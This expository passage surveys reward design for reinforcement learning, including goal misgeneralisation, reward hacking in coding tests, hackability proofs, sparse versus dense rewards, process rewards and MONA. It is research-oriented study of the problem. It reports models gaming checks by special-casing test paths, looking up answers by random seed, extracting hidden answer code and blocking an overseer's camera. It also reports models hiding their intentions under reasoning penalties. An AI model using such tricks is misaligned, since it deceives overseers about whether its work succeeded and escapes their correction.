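where π(y) is the output's current probability. Suppose a model produces a bad output 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre output's score rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 ≈ 0.102, compared with 0.01 × 0.84 ≈ 0.008 for the excellent one. The mediocre output therefore gains about 12 times as fast. Once it dominates, nearly every attempt earns 0.5, the variance collapses and learning stalls. Shang and colleagues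 prove that this kind of delay can be arbitrarily long.

If the designers cut the mediocre output's reward to 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent output's score rises. The new reward no longer ranks mediocre above bad, so it fails the stronger test of correctness. But it still gives the best output the highest reward and is easier to learn from.

This applies directly to partial credit for half-right answers, which can slow training if the model is much more likely to produce half-right answers than fully right ones. A plain pass-or-fail reward may then be better. The main proofs cover a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple class of policies. Shang and colleagues also tested measures of reward-model quality that account for how much harm each error does. These measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

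### Reward as a teaching signal

If a system can learn better from an inaccurate reward than from an accurate one, a reward need not describe what is good. Alex Turner argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thinks it is usually better to see a reward for picking up trash as strengthening the parts of a system that recognise trash, look for it and put it away than as a statement of how good it is to have the trash put away. In his words, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Similarly, a trainer who feeds a rat for approaching a lever doesn't care about the rat's position for its own sake.

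Turner also claims that trained systems will not come to value reward above everything else. Whether this is true depends on how the system works. Policy gradient training uses rewards to adjust a network, which can then run without them. The planning agents of Sorg and colleagues, by contrast, calculate expected reward before every move, so they optimise reward directly.

Designers who treat reward as a teaching signal still need a standard of correctness to judge whether the trained system does what they want. The optimal reward problem makes this standard explicit by scoring the agent's behaviour with the objective reward, whatever reward the agent itself uses.

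### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even an oracle reward may leave a system with the wrong goal. Suppose the corridor's goal is always at the right-hand end in training. One learner learns to head for the goal and another learns to move right. They behave identically during training, so they earn the same return under the sparse reward and under A\*. If the goal is later placed to the left of where they start, the second learner walks away from it. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

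*Reward Function Design*, an introductory guide, distinguishes this from *specification gaming*, where the reward itself favours behaviour the programmers don't want. In many systems, a learned value function evaluates plans before the system carries them out. Training makes the value function approximate the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. The reward can correct a bad plan only after it has been carried out, which may be too late if the plan was to change the reward.

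The guide gives the human example of addictive drugs, which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking them would be rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect changes their own reward function. These choices are sensible for people, but similar behaviour in an AI system would make it hard for the programmer to predict what the system would try to do. The analogy explains how the failure could happen, but not how often it would happen in AI systems.

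In the corridor, the designers could avoid the problem by varying the goal's position during training, so that always moving right no longer works. Without that change, a reward could separate the two learners only if it depended on how each makes its decisions, not just on its behaviour. The guide discusses such rewards and describes them as important in the human brain but rare in AI research.

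### What happens as learners improve

A reward fitted to a weak learner can become harmful if the learner gets stronger. The corridor bonus fails once the learner plans further ahead, and a penalty for passing a pit could make a better planner take needlessly long detours.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Rewarding a useful step can help a learner that would not otherwise find it, but a stronger learner may pursue the step at the expense of the goal.

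Testing a reward model before training gives only limited assurance that it will work during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model may predict preferences well on its test data and still fail once training begins, because training moves the language model towards whatever outputs score highest. The reward has to be reliable for those outputs, which may differ considerably from the test data.

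The same problem limits Shang and colleagues' finding that errors on very unlikely outputs are harmless. Their guarantee covers a fixed amount of training, and it requires those outputs to start below a probability that shrinks exponentially with training time.

*Reward Function Design* considers stopping training early too crude a way to limit the damage. Too much training can produce a system whose motives fit the reward so closely that it exploits every error in it. If training is too short, the system's motives may depend on the order in which it happened to learn things.

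Designers could instead change the reward as the learner improves, starting with a proxy that is easy to learn from and switching to a more accurate reward later. The Pythia experiment suggests that the switch might have to come early, since the proxy's advantage lasted only about one pass through the prompts. To know when to switch, designers would have to keep measuring the true objective during training. The researchers could measure it because they had chosen ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. Developers who train on real human preferences must rely on slow and expensive human judgements, or on another proxy.

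## Does an outcome reward express what is wanted?

Developers who plan to start with an easy proxy and then switch to a more accurate reward need to have that second reward. For many tasks, the obvious candidate is a check on the final result. Such a check can fall short on correctness in three ways, although the common view rates it "high". A learner may pass the check without succeeding at the task. The check may ignore how the learner got the result and what it damaged along the way. For some goals, no reward on single states and actions is correct.

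### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Developers often train coding models by running each program the model writes against a set of tests and rewarding the model if the program passes. A computer can apply this check exactly, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept wrong code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues in open-source software, each with the fix that the project adopted. Rajan asked a language model to write changes that would pass the tests without solving the issue, ran them, and compared their behaviour with that of the project's fix. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing change that behaved differently on 11 of 49 tasks. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so on about 28, finding more of the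 faults in the same tests. Many of these changes differed from the fix only in cases that the issue did not mention. Even for the stronger model, only about 22% of tasks had a passing change that differed from the fix in a case that the issue described.

Those models had been told to cheat. Rajan also checked a public collection of code changes that developers had used to train a coding agent. All of the changes had passed their tests. Of the 873 that differed from the reference fix, 169 behaved differently in a case that the issue described. A language model reviewed those 169 and judged 60, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong, but no person checked its judgements. One of the wrong changes made an exception for the exact path that the test used. Another recognised the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table.

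Errors like these are worse for training than random ones. Random mistakes in a check tend to average out, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares exact rewards with deliberately damaged ones. Random noise only weakened the training signal, while training with one overly lenient check reduced the true reward in every replication run.

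Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, show that a model trained with a lenient check can learn a shortcut. In their puzzles, the model is given descriptions of some trains, told which ones go east, and asked for the rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A check that only tests whether the answer labels each train correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound trains. A stricter check renames the trains and tests the answer again, so a real rule still works and a list fails. The researchers trained two identical models, one with each check. For the model trained with the lenient check, a gap between its scores on the two checks opened midway through training and kept growing. For the model trained with the strict check, the gap stayed near zero.

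The damage is not always so clear. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred extra tests per task. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, about 48% had real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the model trained on the extra tests was only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they did not become more common during training.

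The results may differ because listing the trains works on every puzzle, whereas a particular bug usually gets past the tests for only one task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) supports this kind of explanation, since it links both the growth and the suppression of reward hacking to a model's use of the same parameters for every prompt. Zhang's models were also small and trained only briefly, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

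Clear instructions also help reduce reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that all three commercial coding agents it tested hacked rewards, but did so far more often on ambiguous problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as the models improved, although the results don't rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 suggests how much an outcome score can depend on how cheating is treated. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

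| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It also thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. If a training reward depended only on the final score, cheating would be treated as in the last row and would earn the full reward.

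### What the check leaves out

Code can do what the tests intend and still be unacceptable. In a study by METR (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, but others broke unrelated code or were badly written. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so they might have done better with a chance to revise.

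*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an exact account of when such omissions are safe. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A proxy may give two policies equal value when one has a higher true reward, but it must never reverse their order.

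In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone (true return 1) to the other two rooms (true return 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
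| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom (true return 2.5) to the kitchen alone (true return 3) |

Leaving out the kitchen is safe in the first row, but leaving out both the kitchen and the bedroom is not. In the last row, the proxy's best policy is still to clean all three rooms, so the proxy passes the weaker test of correctness. It causes harm if the robot doesn't clean all three, for instance because it has time for only some of them.

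The safe examples depend on the robot making definite choices. The paper proves that if the robot can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same value, which makes it useless for training. The first row shows why. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so only half the time, has a true return and a proxy return of 0.5, so the proxy prefers the worse robot. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only those that are almost free of randomness. But for a finite set of policies, such as all those without randomness, there is always some safe proxy that doesn't copy the true ranking exactly.

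So a reward for one narrow outcome will almost certainly be hackable if the designers also care about other things. But a single misranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the learner is to encounter the pair. The definition also counts policies that score very well on the true reward but poorly on the proxy, which training on the proxy would rarely find. The paper says that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cites experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies and saw hacking in five of nine settings.

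Training can favour reaching a goal over how it is reached, though. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one world, a shortcut to the goal passes through a hazardous area. All four models tended to take it whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score. Both scores could reach about 40, so a policy could do well on both. When they trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap widened, because the models settled on strategies that already earned reward before they found safer ones.

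The prompts did not explain the rules, so some of the low scores may reflect confusion. In a different environment, telling one model its goal raised its hidden score from about −9 to 22, still well below the maximum of about 45.

### Goals that no such reward can express

In the cases so far, a more complete reward could in principle fix the problem. But the usual kind of reward, called *Markov*, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and no such reward can express the ranking of policies described in the first section. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward can express some simple tasks either. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the learner may pick any direction as long as it keeps to it.

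A smaller version shows the difficulty. A learner passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its first choice does not affect what it finds in the second room. The designers want it to turn the same way both times. Let the rewards be a_L and a_R for turning left and right in the first room, and b_L and b_R in the second, with any discount already included. The four policies have these returns:

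- left, left: a_L + b_L;
- right, right: a_R + b_R;
- left, right: a_L + b_R;
- right, left: a_R + b_L.

The returns of the two consistent policies add up to the same total as those of the two inconsistent ones. If both consistent policies are the best, both inconsistent ones must be equally good. The designers can't even make both consistent policies somewhat better than both inconsistent ones, because the consistent policies' total would then be larger.

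The designers could solve this by including the first choice in the state, so that the reward in the second room can depend on it. Abel and colleagues avoid rewards that depend on history partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly. A language model's state already includes everything it has written, so a check on the finished answer can reward consistency. This problem matters more for robots and other learners whose state leaves out part of their history.

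To test how often such tasks occur, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the policies in a set differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none, but it needs a complete description of the environment.

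### How an oracle inherits the fault

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking given by the original reward, including its mistakes. Take the corridor with the bug that lets a learner jump from cell 3 straight to the goal, and suppose the outcome reward pays for this as if the learner had walked. If the designers calculate V\* from that reward, with γ = 0.99, cells 3, 4 and 5 have values of 1, 0.99 and 0.9801. The shaped rewards are then

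- jump from cell 3: 1 − 1 = 0;
- move right from cell 3: 0.99 × 0.99 − 1 ≈ −0.020;
- move right from cell 4: 0.99 × 0.9801 − 0.99 ≈ −0.020;
- move left from cell 4: 0.99 × 1 − 0.99 = 0.

Once a learner has walked past the bug without using it, the shaping penalises it for going on but not for turning back to use the bug. The shaping therefore guides the learner perfectly towards the wrong behaviour, whereas under the sparse reward it might have taken a long time to find the jump.

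Even with correct values, an oracle reward can favour the wrong behaviour if the outcome reward is wrong. Suppose the designers use the values for walking to the goal without jumping, which are 0.941 in cell 3 and 0 at the goal. Each move to the right earns 0, but the jump earns 1 − 0.941 ≈ 0.059, so the reward still favours the jump.

The same thing can happen in coding. If the value of a half-written program is its chance of passing the tests, a line that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer will greatly increase that value. A process reward based on these values would reward the line as soon as the model wrote it, even if the step rewards contained no errors. Çağatan and Zhao likewise found that finer credit assignment did not close the gap in the grid worlds.

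### Repairing the check

Supporters of outcome rewards reply that these faults are at least in one place. Designers who find that a test accepts wrong programs can replace the test without working out how ten bonuses interact. The stricter check in the train puzzles shows how effective one change can be. Potential-based shaping keeps this advantage. If the designers stop rewarding the jump in the corridor, walking becomes the best policy again, even with the old potential.

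Designers can also look for faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the check, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model and flagged tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This audit takes little compute, and it predicted well where training would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

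Audits remain necessary during training because the reward record does not distinguish wrongly accepted answers from correct ones. In experiments on simple one-step learning problems, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that an audit-based correction reduced hacking and increased the number of correct answers.

But repairing tests can introduce new errors. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model failed on the correct fix, so using them would have penalised correct solutions. Tests written by people can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI explains in its audit of coding evaluations that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. To catch faulty repairs, Rajan ran every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong one, and obtained a working test for 290 of 324 known wrong fixes.

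That method needs a correct fix to compare with, and it only deals with faults that somebody has already found. The maintainers of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and, in a single round of attacks, found 23 that still accepted wrong code.

Steven Byrnes expects this cycle of testing and repair to fail eventually. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he describes the usual routine of training a system, seeing what it does, and changing the reward if it does something unwanted. He thinks this works well today, but that a system good enough at planning would expect its programmers to step in and would hide its behaviour from them. The coding experiments don't test this prediction about future systems. They do show that a repaired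 test still covers only what somebody can write as a test. Many of the faults that METR's reviewers objected to, such as poor style, are hard to test for in this way.

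## Do step-by-step rewards lead to more exploitation or less?

Designers who can't write a complete test of the final result might try to cover what their test misses by also rewarding good steps. Predictions differ on whether this increases or reduces reward hacking.

On the pessimistic view, every term added to a reward gives the learner something else to exploit. Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack for this reason. They cite a boat-racing game that rewarded an agent for winning and collecting items along the way. The agent circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never finished the race.

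In the climbing robot example, porby made the optimistic prediction that every added reward term rules out some unwanted solutions. Yang and colleagues partly agree, because a model rewarded only for its answers can be right for the wrong reasons, and accurate step rewards can keep its reasoning sound.

Both predictions can be true of the same reward. In the corridor, the bonus for moving right removed the incentive to jump but created the endless loop. The effect depends largely on what the step reward measures. It might measure a proxy for progress, such as the number of items collected. It might give partial credit for the outcome, such as credit for each test a program passes. Or it might measure how good the step itself was.

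### How experts write dense rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how people write dense rewards in practice. In a survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A survey of autonomous driving papers by Knox and other co-authors found that every paper it covered had used trial and error too.

The driving survey also applied eight sanity checks to the rewards and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check calculates how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a completed trip, −5 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Each value looks reasonable by itself, but together they make driving score better on average than parking as long as fewer than two in three trips end in a crash.

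Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for a simple task. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. In the task, an agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

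Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A sparse reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have expressed the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants wrote a dense reward.

Most of these rewards misspecified the task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants had a reward whose best policy was also best for the task, but only 47% did when the two were as far apart as possible.

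One participant gave the agent 1 when it was fed and not thirsty, 0.3 when hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 when fed but thirsty, and −1 when both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 on most steps, even though the reward ranks the four conditions sensibly. On a nine-step walk to the food, the agent would have only a 39% chance of arriving without becoming thirsty, and it would receive −1 for each step it spent hungry and thirsty.

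The researchers identify this way of thinking as the main cause of the errors. About 83% of the participants chose numbers by asking how good each condition was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The agent at the water is following the reward as written, not exploiting an obscure loophole. The designer rewarded a proxy for progress without checking what would happen if the agent collected that reward repeatedly.

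### Rewards tuned to one learner

Trial and error also tends to produce rewards that work only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water task with one algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked them by the true score of the resulting agents. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

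Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained four algorithms on 107 of the rewards that participants had tried, and the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The sparse reward was the best one for two of the four algorithms.

The participants' own choices showed the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, which is four more per episode out of a possible 200. The 68% makes the problem sound worse than it is, because a discarded reward had several chances to do better by a fairly small margin. Some of the gaps were huge, though. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward scored 138,092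 and their submitted reward scored only 1,031.

This kind of overfitting differs from reward hacking, since an overfitted reward may describe the task perfectly even if another learner learns very little from it. But overfitting makes misstated rewards harder to spot, because a designer who sees good results with one learner has little reason to look for faults that another would expose.

The study used one toy task and gave the designers only an hour, so the percentages may not carry over to professional projects. But the designers had a precise score to aim for and only four numbers to choose, which should have made their job unusually easy.

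### Sparse and dense rewards in network defence

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared trained agents instead of designers. The agents defended simulated computer networks against an attacker that spreads from machine to machine. The simulations ran in Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and in the more realistic MiniCAGE, with 13 machines in three sections.

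They trained agents with five rewards:

- sparse positive: +1 for each step on which no machine is compromised;
- sparse negative: −1 for each step on which every machine is compromised;
- sparse positive-negative: both of these;
- dense: −1 per compromised machine at each step;
- complex dense: the same, plus penalties for costly defensive actions.

In MiniCAGE, the sparse rewards also depended on whether the attacker had left the user section or affected the main operational server. The complex dense reward was the simulator's standard one, and the researchers did not test the simpler dense reward there.

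To compare the agents fairly, Bates and colleagues counted the compromised machines at each step, including any that the defender restored before the step ended, which the usual rewards miss. They trained 25 agents for each setting and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes. They also measured risk as the average result in the worst 5% of cases. The table shows the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better.

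| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards given for a clean network worked much better than the dense rewards. With 50 machines and an attacker that always moved first, all 25 agents trained with each of these two rewards found the best possible policy, while no agent trained with a dense reward did.

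This result counts against the dense rewards, but it is not a case of exploitation. Restoring every machine as soon as it was compromised would have earned the highest possible score under the simpler dense reward too, because no machine would still be compromised at the end of a step. The agents failed to learn this correct policy. Adding penalties for defensive actions made little difference to the average.

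The results in MiniCAGE were more mixed. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward did slightly better on average than those trained with the standard dense reward, but considerably worse in the worst 5% of cases. They let the attacker gain high-level access to the operational section 0.33 times per episode, compared with 8.12 times for the dense-reward agents. But they let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03, so an owner who cared mainly about that server would prefer the dense-reward agents.

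The agents with the sparse positive reward also used the "restore" action less often, although their reward did not penalise it. The penalties in the standard reward were apparently not needed to prevent overuse.

Bates and colleagues measured reliability in two ways. The first was how smoothly agents improved during training. In Yawning Titan, agents with sparse rewards improved much more smoothly than those with dense rewards. As defined in the paper, this measure does not adjust for the size of the rewards, so some of the difference may come from the larger numbers in the dense rewards. The second measure, which does adjust for size, was how much final performance varied between training runs. In Yawning Titan, the sparse positive and simpler dense rewards tied at 0.12. In MiniCAGE, results varied more with the sparse positive reward (0.46) than with the standard dense one (0.31).

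The successful sparse rewards had an advantage that many tasks don't offer, because each episode started with the network clean or nearly clean. The agents received the reward from the beginning and had to learn how to keep it. The sparse negative reward did badly partly because, as the defender improved, it saw fewer total defeats to learn from. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

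### Partial credit for an intermediate choice

*ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer possible case of exploitation. It trained a language model to answer questions by querying a database. The model first acted as a *retriever*, choosing which columns of the database were relevant, and then as a *generator*, writing a query using only those columns.

The generator received a reward if its query returned the right result. For the retriever, the researchers kept a record of the sets of columns that successful queries had used. The sparse version of the retriever's reward required an exact match with the most frequent set. The dense version gave partial credit:

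reward = coverage − 0.5 × noise

Coverage is the largest share of any one recorded set that the retriever included. Noise is the share of the columns the retriever chose that appear in none of the recorded sets.

Suppose successful queries have used either {name, city} or {name, postcode, region}. A retriever that chooses only {name, postcode} gets two-thirds of the full dense reward, even though the generator may be unable to write a correct query without the region. A retriever that chooses all four columns gets the full dense reward, because it covers both sets and none of its columns counts as noise. The sparse reward gives nothing for either choice, whereas the dense reward gives partial credit for choosing too few columns and doesn't penalise some choices of too many.

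The table shows the results on BIRD, a set of realistic database questions. To measure the retriever alone, the researchers passed the columns it selected to a separate, fixed model.

| Stage of training | Retriever alone | Both stages together |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| After training with the dense retriever reward | 62.3% | 62.1% |
| After training with the sparse retriever reward | 64.2% | 65.3% |

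The dense reward improved the retriever by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the sparse one, and lowered the whole system's accuracy by 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that the retriever converged on choices that looked reasonable but were incomplete, which would be a form of reward hacking.

They also suggest that the retriever's updates may have interfered with the generator's learning, because the same network performed both stages. The dense reward gave the retriever frequent feedback, which made its updates about twice as large as the generator's for much of training. This explanation fits the fall in overall accuracy better, since the retriever itself had improved slightly. The experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters and can't separate the two causes.

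Both of these retriever rewards apply to an intermediate step, and the stricter one worked better. The problem here may therefore come more from giving partial credit for a choice that is useful only when complete than from using step rewards.

### Splitting the outcome into parts

Partial credit doesn't always create a new loophole. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared two rewards for a small coding model. One gave 3 points only if a program passed all its tests. The other gave 3 points multiplied by the share of tests passed. Both also gave half a point for code that compiled.

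The environment had a deliberate flaw. If the model's program defined its own version of the function that ran the tests, that version replaced the real one. A program could then "pass" without solving anything and earn the full reward under either scheme.

Models trained with the dense reward started hacking slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, they hacked about as much as the others and solved only slightly more problems.

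The first hack appeared at about the same time in both versions, but it took slightly longer to become common with the dense reward. This may be because the training algorithm reinforces each attempt according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the average for that problem.

Suppose one of four attempts is a hack that earns 3, and the other three are honest and pass none, one-third and two-thirds of the tests. Under the sparse reward, the four attempts earn 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the hack is 1.73 standard deviations above average. Under the dense reward, they earn 3, 0, 1 and 2, and the hack is only 1.34 standard deviations above average. The hack stands out less when honest partial solutions also earn rewards, but it still earns the most, so training eventually favours it.

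In this experiment, the dense reward used the same tests as the sparse one but divided the credit more finely, so it added no new way to reach the full reward and did not remove the old one. Unlike potential-based shaping, splitting credit by tests can change how policies are ranked. A policy that reliably passes 60% of the tests earns more reward on average than one that passes all of them half the time and none otherwise, although only the second ever produces a working program.

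### When a model scores each step

For mathematical reasoning, there are usually no intermediate tests to run, so developers train a *process reward model* to score the steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) wrote that it did not use one to train its R1 reasoning model because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels would not scale. DeepSeek-AI also wrote that a model-based process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model would need more computing power and complicate the whole process.

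DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, where the language model is not being trained to raise the scores. Its account is short and does not compare hacking rates, so "inevitably" reflects the developers' experience more than a measured result. But they had a practical reason to want a process reward that worked, so their decision to avoid process rewards carries some weight.

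One weakness lies in how training combines the scores. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards together, so a long solution can earn more than a short one simply by having more steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) identifies this as a cause of reward hacking and proposes using the lowest score instead:

value at step t = min(r_t, r_(t+1), …, r_T)

where r_t is the score for step t and T is the last step. A chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step, so this is a natural choice.

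The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another option, rewarding each step with the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. These logarithms are never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. The table compares the three methods using a process reward model that gives 0.9 to steps that look sound and 0.1 to an obvious error.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Sum of logarithms |
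|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 2.7 | 0.9 | −0.32 |
| Five sound steps and one error | 4.6 | 0.1 | −2.83 |
| Three sound steps and ten steps of padding | 11.7 | 0.9 | −1.37 |

The sum ranks the correct, concise solution last. The minimum ranks it level with the padded one and well above the one with an error. Summing the logarithms ranks it first, but also encourages the model to fit its reasoning into as few steps as possible. A blank answer would score 0, the best possible total, so this method also needs an outcome reward.

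*Stop Summation* illustrates the difference with a real training example. Using the sum made the model more likely to write general "thinking" steps and less likely to write incorrect solution steps. Using the minimum made every step of the failed solution less likely, with the largest reduction at the first mistake. Yang and colleagues report that switching from the sum to the minimum substantially reduced hacking.

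Adding the scores is much like rewarding each step with Q^μ in the two-room example, and the remedy is again to reward only the change in score. If the score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, padding that leaves the estimate at 0.9 then earns no reward.

None of these formulas can correct a bad score. If every false step scores 0.9, for example, the minimum is also 0.9. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model scores steps that look plausible higher than steps that are valid, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Yang and colleagues describe models that imitate the style of careful reasoning, for instance by inserting transition words and logical markers. In such cases, the process reward model is measuring a proxy for a good step.

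### Approval that ignores what happens later

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", uses step rewards to reduce one kind of exploitation. An overseer judges each step by how useful it seems for the future, and training reinforces the step using only its immediate reward, which includes the overseer's approval.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. This is a *multi-step* hack because writing easy tests only leads to a reward at the next step, when the model writes the program.

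Suppose the program has a 40% chance of passing strict tests and a 90% chance of passing easy ones, and passing earns a reward of 1. Suppose also that the overseer gives strict tests an approval of 0.6 and easy ones 0.3.

| What the test-writing step is trained on | Strict tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward only | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Approval plus later reward | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Approval only, as in MONA | 0.6 | 0.3 |

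Adding the overseer's approval to the usual return isn't enough, because the later reward still makes easy tests more attractive. The model learns to write strict tests only when training doesn't credit the later reward to the step where it writes them. The overseer only has to prefer strict tests, even if it doesn't notice that easy ones are part of a plan to cheat.

The same pattern appeared in two other settings. In one, a grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, but MONA prevented this. Blocking the camera has no value in itself, so an agent that gains nothing from the later boxes has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves.

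MONA supports the optimistic prediction, but for a different reason from porby's. Detailed feedback helps in these experiments because it replaces the incentive to plan for later rewards. If the overseer based its approval on which steps had led to high rewards in the past, that incentive could return. For example, the overseer might start approving of easy tests because programs tend to pass them.

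The method also gives up some of the benefits of outcome rewards. An agent trained this way won't learn a plan that works if its early steps look pointless to the overseer.

It also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as writing an explanation that fools the overseer. Yang and colleagues cite work by Baker and co-workers showing that strong pressure on individual steps can backfire. Light pressure on a model's written reasoning sometimes improved its performance, but heavy penalties for undesirable reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving.

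## How much guidance do learners still need?

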